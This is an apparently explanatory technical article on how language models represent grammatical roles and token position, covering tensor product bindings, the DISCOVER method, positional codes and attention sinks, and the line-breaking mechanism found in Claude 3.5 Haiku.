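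The outer product is a table in which each number of f is multiplied by each number of r. Let "critic" be (1, 2), "writers" (3, 0), the subject role (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). "The critic praises the writers" then gives, leaving out the verb:

```
critic ⊗ subject    writers ⊗ object       sum
     1   1               3  −3            4  −2
     2   2               0   0            2   2
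```

To find the subject, we multiply the sum by an unbinding vector, whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here that vector is (0.5, 0.5). The first row gives 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector of "critic". The unbinding vector for the object, (0.5, −0.5), gives (3, 0), the vector of "writers". If the writers praise the critic instead, the sum has the rows (4, 2) and (2, −2), and the same unbinding vectors give "writers" as the subject and "critic" as the object. Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

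A language model would not store this table so tidily, so McCoy and colleagues write its numbers as one long vector x and allow a further transformation, Wx + b, which can stretch, rotate and shift the vector. The result has no visible pattern, but the word in each role may still be recoverable.

### Comparing role schemes with DISCOVER

The DISCOVER method fits such a formula to the vectors of an existing model. The researcher chooses a role scheme, and training finds the word vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring the formula's output as close as possible to the model's vectors. To test the fit, the researcher passes the formula's output to a network that normally reads the model's vectors. The score is the share of cases in which that network still produces the whole correct output.

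For "The critic praises the writers", four of the possible schemes assign these roles:

| Scheme | "critic" | "writers" |
|---|---|---|
| place from the left | second | fifth |
| place from both ends | second from left, fourth from right | fifth from left, last |
| syntactic | subject | object |
| no roles | present | present |

McCoy and colleagues first used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. A scheme that defines each letter's role by its position from both ends of the list fitted all the networks well, with average scores of at least 0.973. Another scheme, which defines the role by the letters on either side, did worse despite having 729 roles to the first scheme's 21, so the number of roles does not explain the good fit.

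They then studied the period in seven language models, the older GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters and six others with 8 to 27 billion. For each model they took the period's vector at five depths, from the first layer to the last. Since a language model does not normally output the sentence it has just read, they trained a separate decoder to reproduce the sentence from just one of these vectors. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no mistakes at any depth. For longer sentences with varied structure, it usually reproduced more than half of them word for word.

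The decoder's result is already perfect at the first layer, where the period has attended to the sentence only once. One round of attention is enough to make five words recoverable, so a decoder's success does not show that the model has built up a summary over many layers.

The decoders did make it possible to compare role schemes:

| Vectors | Best scheme | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| small networks that copy letters | both ends | place from the left usually beats place from the right |
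| small networks that reverse letters | both ends | place from the right usually beats place from the left |
| period after a list of nouns | both ends | the preceding word as role does much worse |
| period after "The spy helped the poet" | subject, verb, object | perfect score |
| period after varied sentences | both ends | syntactic roles do much worse |

The perfect score for subject, verb and object does not show that the period stores grammatical roles. All sentences in that test had the same form, so the subject was always the second word from the left and the fourth from the right. As McCoy and colleagues point out, grammatical role and word position are equivalent in that case.

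The varied sentences, which include passives, relative clauses and subordinate clauses with "when", "after" or "before", separate a word's syntactic role from its place in the sentence. The researchers defined syntactic role as the word's path of dependency links to the top of the tree, for example "adjective of the subject of the main verb". Place counted from both ends of the sentence fitted better than syntactic role in all seven models. This might have been because the decoder was trained to reproduce the words in order, so the researchers trained new decoders to write out a syntax tree instead. Place from both ends still fitted best. The period seems to store mainly the order of the words, and the decoder seems to work out the tree from that order.

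This could also help explain the weak results of Denning and colleagues, whose classifiers for who did what to whom mostly read the period's vector. If the vector stores words by their position in the sentence, it contains enough information to identify the agent. But the agent comes early in an active sentence and late in a passive one, so a linear classifier may find no direction that works for both.

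In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the decoder reproduced 71% of the varied sentences from the real vectors but 96% from DISCOVER's approximations, although it had been trained only on the real ones. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors follow the role structure imperfectly and that DISCOVER produces a cleaner version. This is plausible, since the decoder must have learned to rely on that structure. However, a good fit does not prove that a model uses every part of the scheme. A model that recorded only positions from the left would also fit the scheme that counts from both ends, because training could ignore the position from the right.

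The vectors might not combine words with roles. A model could instead have one vector for "critic as subject" and an unrelated one for "critic as object". To test this, the researchers withheld some pairs from DISCOVER's training, such as certain nouns in certain places, and then tested it on sentences and lists that contained them. If the pairs were unrelated, DISCOVER could do no better than put the n unplaced words into the n empty places at random, which succeeds in one of n! cases (one in 120 for five words). It did far better than that at nearly all depths, except in some models' first layers, but it needed a penalty that discourages it from treating each pair separately. In three models tested with five withheld pairs, it scored 0.00 without the penalty and 0.86 to 0.90 with it.

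### Editing the vector

If a vector is a sum of bindings, subtracting one binding and adding another can replace a word. Let "poet" be (0, 1) in the earlier example. Subtracting critic ⊗ subject from the sum and adding poet ⊗ subject gives the rows (3, −3) and (1, 1). Unbinding the subject now returns (0, 1), the vector for "poet", and the object is still "writers".

McCoy and colleagues made 1,000 such edits to period vectors after lists of five nouns and 1,000 after sentences with two clauses, such as "The spy helped the poet, and the chef called the judge". Each edit replaced one noun. The decoder then reproduced the edited text almost as accurately as unedited text. But the decoder is a separate network, so the test does not show that the language model would respond to the edit.

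For this they used GPT-OSS-20B, which had to turn sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question, and also do arithmetic, logic and coding tasks. At every layer, they approximated the vectors of all input tokens that varied between examples. They assumed that each token stores itself and all earlier tokens, and that the role of a stored word combines its own syntactic position with that of the token storing it. Replacing the real vectors with these approximations lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on any of the six tasks. Syntactic roles worked better here than position counted from both ends, which was not the case for the period, but the difference was small on the grammatical tasks.

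Edits based on this scheme changed the model's output as intended in 90.3% of cases, averaged over 31 types of edit. In the present-tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject succeeded in 98.0% of cases, and moving a relative clause in 95.8%. After a successful adjective edit, the model continued as though the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists" instead of "The economists stopped the polite tourists".

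Such an edit might only move a word from one place in the sequence to another. The researchers checked this with pairs of edits that are the same in terms of word order but differ in structure:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian. | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian. |
| The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian. | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian. |

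Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth position. If only position mattered, the edit made for one sentence should also work on the other. For prepositional phrases like these, the matching edit succeeded in at least 94% of cases and the mismatched edit in at most 7%. For relative clauses, the mismatched edit succeeded in up to 61% of cases, so the evidence for structure is weaker there. In all the grammatical tasks, the main clause of the input was active, with the subject first, so the roles could still be those of agent and patient.

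The edits also provide evidence about how much the model relies on the period, although the researchers did not edit the period alone. To replace a noun, the full edit changed the noun's own vector and its traces in all later tokens, including the period. Changing only the noun's own vector worked almost as well, so for these tasks GPT-OSS apparently gets a word's identity mostly from the word itself, and a copy at the period makes little difference. But moving a word to a new role worked much less well without the changes to the other tokens, so information about structure seems to be spread over several tokens.

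### Probes built from bindings

A probe for subjects usually learns its weights from labelled examples, like the noun classifiers described earlier. Zhang and McCoy show that one can calculate the weights from a fitted tensor product formula instead. Given a vector h, the calculation subtracts b, approximately reverses the transformation W, applies the unbinding vector for the chosen role and compares the result with the vector of every candidate word. Each step is linear, so together they form a single linear probe. In symbols, the scores for role j are

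F (uⱼᵀ ⊗ I) W⁺ (h − b),

where the rows of F are the word vectors, uⱼ is the unbinding vector, I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is the approximate inverse of W.

They fitted one formula per model to sentences like "the actor will see the chef", with 77 nouns and 5 verbs, and derived all three probes from it. Besides three language models, they used three embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text. For two of the embedding models, the accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

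| Model | Word to identify | Trained probe | Probe built from bindings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | subject | 99.3 | 89.6 |
| ModernBERT | verb | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| ModernBERT | object | 96.5 | 91.5 |
| EmbeddingGemma | subject | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| EmbeddingGemma | verb | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma | object | 99.9 | 99.8 |

Guessing would identify a noun 1.3% of the time. The calculated probes also came close to the trained ones on the period's vector in the last layer of the three language models. Since the subject and object probes use the same word vectors and differ only in the unbinding vector, this result suggests that the models encode a noun in much the same way whether it is the subject or the object.

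The formula accounted for 64% to 74% of the variation in the period's vector, compared with at least 90% for the embedding models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is worse because training does not optimise the period to represent a sentence. Part of the remaining variation may be information about combinations of words. Only three words varied between these sentences, so any variation that a sum of three separate bindings cannot capture must come from errors in the fit or from how the words combine. For example, the vector might reflect that a chef teaching an actor is less usual than an actor calling a chef.

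A probe for "subject" may be detecting the agent or the first noun instead, as with the SAE latents that Zhang and McCoy tested on this template. In the comparison on varied sentences, the period's vector matched the words' positions better than their syntactic roles, so a probe trained or calculated on the template may well fail on a passive sentence.

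## How token position enters the residual stream

GPT-2 and BERT add a learned position vector to each token's embedding. Models with rotary encoding (RoPE) add no such vector, but their residual streams still come to carry information about how far a token is from the start of the text, as the dense SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B show.

### Models with learned position vectors

GPT-2 small has 1,024 position vectors of 768 numbers each, one for every place in its context window. Training made the vectors for neighbouring positions similar, though nothing in the model's design requires this. A three-dimensional subspace accounts for about 90% of the variance of these vectors, and within it they form a helix from the first positions to the last. The vectors for the very first and very last positions lie off the curve, and those for the first hundred or so positions lie partly outside the subspace.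 Token vectors lie mostly outside it, so the two kinds of vector overlap very little when the model adds them together.

The reason training produces a helix is unknown. One suggestion is that it helps attention heads attend to the token a fixed number of positions back. If position t is at angle tθ on a circle, rotating every query back by nθ aligns token t with token t − n for every t. Positions a full turn apart would share a vector on a circle, but on a helix they differ along the axis. A straight line would also allow a uniform shift, but layer normalisation rescales every vector before attention, which would remove much of the difference between points on the line.

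An SAE trained on the sum of GPT-2's token and position vectors breaks this curve into segments. Of its 24,576 latents, only about 50 respond mainly to position, and most of these cover a range of neighbouring positions, probably because the sparsity penalty discourages separate latents for nearly identical vectors. The positional latents are easy to interpret individually, but they do not capture the curve's overall shape. The SAE was trained on only the first 128 positions. At later positions, positional latents activated as if the token were much earlier in the text, and some latents for particular words activated on the wrong words.

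To follow position beyond the input, Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, ran 6,400 text samples through each of several models and averaged the vectors at each position. If h(c, t) is the vector at position t in text c, the positional component at one layer is

pos(t) = (average of h(c, t) over all texts) − (average over all texts and positions).

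Differences in content largely cancelled out, and the remainder formed a smooth curve, often a spiral, at most layers. The table gives averages over the layers for web text. Relative size compares the size of the positional component along its strongest direction with the size of the full vectors along their own strongest direction.

| Model | Positional encoding | Estimated dimensions | Relative size |
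|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 |
| BERT | learned vectors | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM | penalty on distant tokens in attention (ALiBi) | 10.2 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 9.4 | 0.14 |

BLOOM and Llama 2 also have a positional component, though a much smaller one, even though they add no position vectors to the stream. In GPT-2, the layers must write positional information of their own in addition to what comes from the input, because the component's vectors before and after the first layer are nearly at right angles and their average length grows more than a hundredfold over the network.

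Such averages could reflect content, since many texts open in similar ways. Song and Zhong found a similar curve when they gave BLOOM random tokens, which rules out this explanation for that model. They also link the curve to attention. In over 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional part of the attention score is higher for the token's own position than for any earlier one at more than 80% of positions. Because neighbouring positions have similar vectors, the tokens just before the current one also get high scores.

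*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) identifies a subspace for position without averaging by position. The method rotates the residual stream and divides it into subspaces in which each vector is as close as possible to its nearest neighbour. At layer 4 of GPT-2 small (12 layers, counted from 0), one subspace encodes the current position. For a token at about position 118, the most similar vectors in this subspace came from tokens near the same position in unrelated texts. Other subspaces at that layer encode the current token, the previous token and the topic. Huang and Hahn inferred what these subspaces encode from examples. Their interventions tested other kinds of information, so it is unclear how much GPT-2 relies on the position subspace.

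### Position from the causal mask alone

A model with no positional encoding can still derive a token's position from the number of tokens that token can attend to. If tokens are numbered from 0, token i can attend to i + 1 tokens, including itself. A first-layer head that scores them all equally gives each a weight of 1/(i + 1). If the head's value vector is v for the first token and zero for all others, its output at token i is v/(i + 1).

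| Token i | Weight on the first token | Difference from the next token's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a transformer can compute a token's position i using three coordinates of each vector. The first is 1 for every token, and the keys depend only on it, so all attention scores are equal. The second is 1 only for a special start token, and the values depend only on it. The third starts at 0 and stores the attention output, 1/(i + 1), which an MLP block then converts into i. A later head can also compute the distance between tokens i and j, because the dot product of a query containing (−i, 1) and a key containing (1, j) is j − i.

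*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) objects that the proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that a large enough MLP exists but not that a model of practical size contains one. The MLP's task is difficult because the signal changes so little between neighboring tokens (by only 0.0001 at token 100 in the table), and the MLP would have to turn each change into a step of one whole position.

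The proof also doesn't show whether training finds such a solution. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* trained small models without a positional encoding and found that their attention patterns were most similar to those of models with T5's relative encoding, which adds a learned number to each attention score according to the distance between tokens. The patterns were least similar to those of models with RoPE or with absolute encodings, which add a vector for each position to the input.

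Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, tested whether trained models recover absolute position. They trained 24-layer models with 1.3 billion parameters, then used a small network, or probe, to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023, from each layer's vectors. In the model without positional encodings, the probe was at chance at the start of the network but could detect position within four layers. By the middle layer, it was about as accurate as in a model with learned position vectors. Its predictions became less exact further into the text, as expected from a signal like 1/(i + 1).

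The model without a positional encoding also predicted text almost as well as the one with learned vectors, with a perplexity of 13.10 against 13.05 (lower is better). A model trained like BERT, which has no causal mask, had a perplexity of 147.18 without an encoding and 4.06 with learned vectors. This supports the idea that the positional information comes from the mask.

Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen token, and the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. The model must therefore use word order. But shuffling also changes the distances between words, so the result does not show that the model uses absolute position.

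### Similarity between nearby vectors

In a more recent account that does not need a special start token, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose that a model could partly reconstruct token order from the similarities between attention outputs. Under uniform attention, neighbouring tokens receive averages of nearly the same value vectors, so their outputs are similar. If the value vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, the cosine between the average of the first m and the average of the first n is √(m/n), where m < n. For m = 10, this is 0.95 when n is 11, 0.71 when n is 20 and 0.50 when n is 40.

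One study tested six-layer models on four tasks that depend on position, such as reversing a string of digits. For each token, the researchers compared pairs of earlier tokens and counted how often the nearer one had a vector more similar to that token's. This would happen about 50% of the time by chance.

| Vectors | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| input to the first layer | 47% to 49% | 48% to 58% |
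| after layer 1 | 97% to 99% | 80% to 95% |
| after layer 6 | 99% to 100% | 76% to 85% |

The pattern is strongest before training, so it must come from the mask rather than from anything the model has learned. But the pattern is a similarity between pairs of vectors, and when Zuo and colleagues gave a probe single vectors from untrained models, it predicted position poorly. The mask alone therefore makes token order recoverable by comparing tokens, and training has to turn this into an encoding of position within each vector.

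An older account holds that the variance of a vector's numbers encodes position, since this variance shrinks as attention averages over more tokens. In trained models, the variance followed token order less reliably than the similarities, scoring 43% to 85% after layer 6. Neither measure predicted position perfectly, even in models that solved their task, so Zuo and colleagues regard the similarities as only part of the explanation. Their task inputs were at most about 22 tokens long.

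### How position spreads from the first tokens

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, traced position through variants of the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. They too averaged each position's vectors over texts. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct averages, but by layer 7 all positions did. In a variant with no positional encoding, where each token could attend only to the previous 512, the number of distinct positions grew by about 512 with each layer, so positional information seems to spread from the start of the text to later tokens.

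To test this, they removed different parts of the early tokens' vectors from attention. They then measured perplexity and the cosine similarity between the original and new positional averages for tokens after position 256. The "positional deviation" is the difference between a position's average and the mean of all positions.

| Part removed | Similarity, no encoding | Perplexity, no encoding | Similarity, RoPE | Perplexity, RoPE |
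|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 7.56 | 1 | 6.06 |
| positional average, tokens 1 to 4 | −0.18 | over 1,000 | 0.85 | 12.28 |
| positional deviation, tokens 1 to 4 | −0.18 | over 1,000 | 0.17 | over 1,000 |
| positional average, tokens 4 to 256 | 0.91 | 13.36 | 0.99 | 6.24 |
| content, tokens 1 to 4 | 1.00 | 8.20 | 1.00 | 6.63 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the first tokens anchor the positions of later ones. The contrast between the first four tokens and the next 250 is striking, but a perplexity over 1,000 means that the model no longer works as a language model. This general damage may have changed the later positional averages. With RoPE, the result also depends heavily on whether the intervention removes the whole average or only the deviation.

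### Two sources of absolute position under RoPE

RoPE itself encodes only the distance between two tokens, but Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) argue in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that absolute position still enters attention through the softmax and through the residual stream.

Suppose that a score depends only on distance, so that token i gives token j the score f(i − j). The attention weight is then

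a(i, j) = exp(f(i − j)) / Z(i), where Z(i) = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i)).

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator, Z, also depends on i because it has i + 1 terms. For example, suppose exp(f(d)) is 1 at distance 0 and halves with each further token. Z is 1 for the first token, 1.5 for the second and 1.75 for the third, and it approaches 2. A token's attention weight on itself therefore falls from 1 to 0.67 to 0.57 and approaches 0.5. In a head that attends mostly to nearby tokens, the effect of absolute position fades within a few tokens. If all scores are equal, the weight is again 1/(i + 1), which keeps changing over many more tokens.

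In Llama and Mistral models, later tokens can read a fixed reference vector from position 0. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on which token it is, and these models put the same start token before every text. Ruscio and colleagues compared eight prompts in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B and found that the first token's vector did not vary at any layer they measured, as the architecture requires.

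Qwen models don't automatically add a start token, so this vector varies with the first word. Ruscio and colleagues varied only that word. In two heads of Qwen2.5 3B that attend almost entirely to the first token, the word's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of each head's output.

### Measuring the leakage

Ruscio and colleagues call the effect of absolute position on attention "leakage". For each head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens and fitted two regressions to the attention scores. The baseline has a separate free value for every distance i − j, and the full regression adds i and j themselves. Leakage is the gain in explained variance:

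ΔR² = R²(full) − R²(baseline).

If distance alone explains 60% of the variance in a head's scores and the full regression explains 62%, ΔR² is 0.02. The average ΔR² over all heads was between 0.014 and 0.018 in the three main models. In a smaller Llama model, leakage was about the same on random tokens as on natural text, so it does not depend on content.

The researchers then changed attention in every layer without retraining the models. The table gives leakage relative to the normal model.

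| Change | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| causal mask removed | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| RoPE removed | 2.88 | 3.24 | 2.14 |
| RoPE's frequencies scrambled | 2.71 | 2.42 | 2.12 |

Removing the mask reduced the leakage to between 9% and 35% of its original level. Disabling RoPE more than doubled the leakage. Ruscio and colleagues attribute this increase to positional content in the residual stream that RoPE's rotations normally obscure.

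They treat total leakage as the sum of a causal-mask part and a residual-stream part, and count the leakage that remains without the mask as the residual-stream part. They acknowledge that they are assuming the parts add up, and that this is only approximate because removing the mask also changes the vectors the network computes. As an indirect check, they say that the two changes to RoPE had nearly the same effect in every model. That holds for Llama and Mistral, but less so for Qwen, where the factors were 3.24 and 2.42.

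Attributing the causal-mask part to the softmax denominator is also problematic, because the regressions use scores from before the softmax, and the denominator is applied only afterwards. It can affect a score only if an earlier layer has already written its effect into the residual stream. The experiment therefore shows that most leakage depends on the mask, but it does not separate the denominator from the residual stream.

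The size of the residual-stream part also depends on how one averages:

| Share of leakage left without the mask | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| overall | 35% | 9% | 12% |
| first five positions | 39% | 20% | 51% |
| average of the layers' shares | 62% | 21% | 66% |

In Llama, the layers' shares range from 50% to 70%, but the overall share is 35%. The overall share should be a weighted average of the layers' shares and so fall within their range. The figures must come from different calculations, so the balance between the two parts remains uncertain.

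### Early positions and the start token

Most leakage occurs in the first 25 tokens. In Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.296 for the first five positions, 0.080 for the next seven, 0.032 for the 13 after that, and 0.003 beyond position 200. Either a softmax denominator that soon levels off or a start token with unusual scores would produce this decline. The start token is in 5 of the 15 possible pairs among the first five tokens, but in only one of the 101 pairs for token 100.

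Ruscio and colleagues tested the start token's contribution in Llama 3.2 3B by removing the mask and replacing the token's input vector with that of a random token. At the first five positions, what they call the residual-stream part of the leakage fell by 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. They did not trace the remaining 60%. The result shows that the start token contributes to leakage, but not that it does so through a closed path, because without the mask the first token can attend to the whole text.

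Replacing the first token's vector at layer 11 with an average from the middle of the text reduced leakage by 22%, but replacing it at every layer increased leakage by 28%. Ruscio and colleagues suggest that the second intervention added variation between texts at a position where the vector is normally constant.

They also looked for a single place in the network that carries the leakage, this time in Llama 3.2 1B with the mask intact:

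| Intervention | Reduction in leakage |
|---|---|
| removing the direction that best predicts position | 3% |
| disabling the 52 heads that attend most to the first token | 8% |
| disabling 52 random heads | 17% |

The direction from which position is easiest to read thus contributes very little to the leakage. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the residual-stream part of the leakage is spread over many directions. This is plausible because Song and Zhong estimated that the positional component in Llama 2 has about nine dimensions, so removing one dimension would leave most of it in place. All these experiments measured attention scores, so they do not show how much absolute position affects the model's predictions.

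### Attention sinks

In many models, a large share of attention goes to the first token regardless of what it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. If the sink forms on whatever token comes first, the model must be able to detect the first position, whereas a sink that depends on a special start token only shows that the model can detect that token.

Ruscio and colleagues argue that the attention sink depends on the start token rather than on position 0. When they moved the start token to position 8 in a Llama and a Mistral model, a strong sink appeared there. When they replaced the start token with an uncommon word in Llama 3.2 1B, the sink at position 0 almost disappeared.

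Other studies support this for Mistral but not for Llama. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed the start token and counted the heads that gave the first remaining token an attention weight above 0.3.

| Model | With the start token | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.3% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7% | 89.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 1.9% |

In the Llama models, the loss was confined to the first two layers. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, moved the start token to the 16th position instead. In Llama 2 7B, the first position was still a sink in 92% of heads, and the start token formed another sink in 76%. In Mistral, the first position was still a sink in only 17% of heads. Even in the experiment by Ruscio and colleagues, the strongest head in Llama gave the first position an average weight of 0.59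 after the start token had moved. In Llama, then, either the start token or the first position seems to be enough to create a sink. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's dependence on the start token to training with sliding-window attention, in which the first token soon falls outside the window.

The mask also explains how a model can detect the first position. The first token attends only to itself, so attention returns its own value vector unmixed, while later tokens receive an average. Peng and colleagues calculate how this affects length. If the value vectors have length one and an average cosine of c with each other, the expected squared length of a weighted average is

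c + (1 − c) Σp²,

where the p are the attention weights. For the first token, Σp² is 1. Under uniform attention, it is 1/(i + 1) for token i. With c = 0.25, the squared length is 1 for the first token, 0.63 for the second and 0.26 for token 100. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length fell from 0.87 at token 0 to 0.59 at token 64. MLP blocks in the first two layers then amplify the first token's signal into a very long vector with nearly the same direction in every text.

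Kiya and colleagues tested the role of the mask by forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself. That token became a sink in all five models, in 84% of heads in Llama 2 7B but only 15% in Mistral. Giving the first token's key the rotation of a random later position hardly changed the sink in Llama, so RoPE does not seem to be what marks the first position.

Image models are a useful comparison because they have no causal mask. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) found that models with learned position vectors receive position once, at the input, while those with RoPE build it up through the layers. Removing all rotations reduced position probes to chance accuracy. These models represent absolute position relative to the edge of the image.

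## Position codes traced to behaviour: line length and order of mention

Researchers have traced two position codes, neither of them for absolute token position, from the layers where they form to the token the model outputs. One represents the number of characters in a line of text, and the other represents the order in which a text mentions things.

### Breaking lines at a fixed width

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model needs the number of characters since the last line break, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word. Its input contains none of these numbers. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. They removed the line breaks from prose texts and inserted new ones at the last word boundary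 that kept each line within a fixed width, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width.

The main example wraps lines at 50 characters. The text stops after "also called", 42 characters into the line, and the next word should be "aluminum". With the space before it and the period after it, this word needs ten characters, but only eight remain, so Haiku predicts a newline. In a version of the text about tin, the next word is short enough to stay on the line.

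### From token lengths to a character count

A token's input vector carries information about the token's length in characters. In the first layer (layer 0), five attention heads turn these lengths into an estimate of the character count. Each head attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens.

One of the five heads attends to the newline for about four tokens and then to up to eight recent tokens. An average token has about four characters, so while the head attends to the newline, its output represents roughly 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Once the newline is out of range, the output represents (4 + 8) × 4 = 48. The head also corrects for recent tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The other heads switch at different points in the line. Each head's output varies almost along a single direction, but the sum of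 the outputs follows a curve. The estimate from the five heads accounts for 93% of the variance in the true character count (R² = 0.93). Adding the important heads of the next layer raises R² to 0.97.

To see the shape of the code, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among these averages, which lay on a continuous curve that resembles a helix in the first three dimensions. This curve is a one-dimensional manifold, because a single number, the count, determines a point's place on it.

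A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own would have suggested that the model represents the count along a straight line. The count is also less exact than this figure implies. Classifiers trained to pick the exact count had a root mean squared error of about five characters, which is enough to misjudge whether "aluminum" fits. The representation becomes more precise over the following layers.

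### Why one curve can look like many separate features

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the character count through the latents of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten latents each responded to a range of counts. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges became wider further into the line, and two latents were active for most counts.

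A circle shows how a few latents can reproduce a continuous curve. Suppose the count goes around a circle once every 100 characters, and an autoencoder has latents that point to the places for 0, 25, 50 and 75. Each point on the circle is then a sum of at most two latents:

| Count | Point on the circle | Latent for 0 | Latent for 25 | Latent for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
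| 10 | (0.81, 0.59) | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 25 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | (−0.81, 0.59) | 0 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The representation can be correctly described either as four latents that each detect one range or as a circle formed by the averages. Likewise, the ten latents in Haiku closely reproduce the average vectors for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions.

Crosscoders of different sizes found latents with similar ranges, which suggests that the number of latents is not entirely arbitrary, even though an autoencoder could always divide the curve more finely. There was some further splitting, with three latents covering the range from about 20 to 45 characters: one for lines of any width, one mainly for wide lines and one mainly near the end of a line.

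### Estimating the room left on the line

Newline tokens carry a similar code for the width of the line they end. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the current count. The heads' query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so a count matches a slightly larger width.

Rotation makes it possible to detect a difference with a dot product. Place count i at the angle iθ on a circle and width k at the angle kθ. If a head rotates the count forward by eθ, the dot product of the two points is

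cos((k − i − e)θ),

which is largest when exactly e characters are left. For θ = 3° and e = 8:

| Width | Count | Characters left | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 72 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | −0.10 |

The same head therefore works for any width. If the model stored both numbers along straight lines, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing as either number increases and has no peak at a particular difference between them. The peak in the example is broad because a circle has only two dimensions. Adding dimensions in which the curve turns faster makes the peak narrower.

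One head is still not enough to distinguish all the counts of remaining characters, because it would respond nearly the same way to 5 and 17. Haiku has several sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets. In the set that Gurnee and colleagues examined most closely, the first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters left and again between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Their combined outputs trace a curve in two dimensions on which all the counts are well separated. Latents that detect an approaching boundary appear about a third of the way through the model.

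### The decision to break the line

At about 90% of the model's depth, the room left on the line and the length of the next token vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The line should end when the length of the next word, n, exceeds the room left, r. Because the subspaces are nearly perpendicular, r and n can be treated as separate axes and a straight line separates the two cases, which makes the decision linear. In the example, r is 8 and n is 10, so the line should end.

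Gurnee and colleagues built this boundary from average vectors and applied it to real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it should not, the boundary ranked the two correctly 91% of the time (chance is 50%). Some errors occur because Haiku does not always predict the right next word.

The mechanism also seems to depend mainly on the most likely next word. A more thorough one would shift the probability of every word too long for the line to the newline. The researchers compared Haiku's predictions at line ends with its predictions for the same text without newlines, and the results did not match such a shift. The researchers also leave open how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles words of more than one token.

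### Changing the count and misleading it

Removing the count subspace from one early layer substantially worsened Haiku's predictions only where the next token was a newline. Removing random subspaces of the same size did not have this effect. On the "aluminum" text, the researchers also replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter the prediction of a newline. The same kind of replacement for the room left, in its two-dimensional subspace, also altered the prediction. These replacements are good evidence that Haiku uses both codes, but the detailed results come from a single text.

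The researchers also used the mechanism to predict inputs that would mislead the model. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the characters @@. In a git diff, a format for listing changes to a file, @@ marks the start of a section, so a line count might reasonably start there. When the researchers inserted @@ into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length, the heads attended partly to @@, and the model's newline prediction was disrupted.

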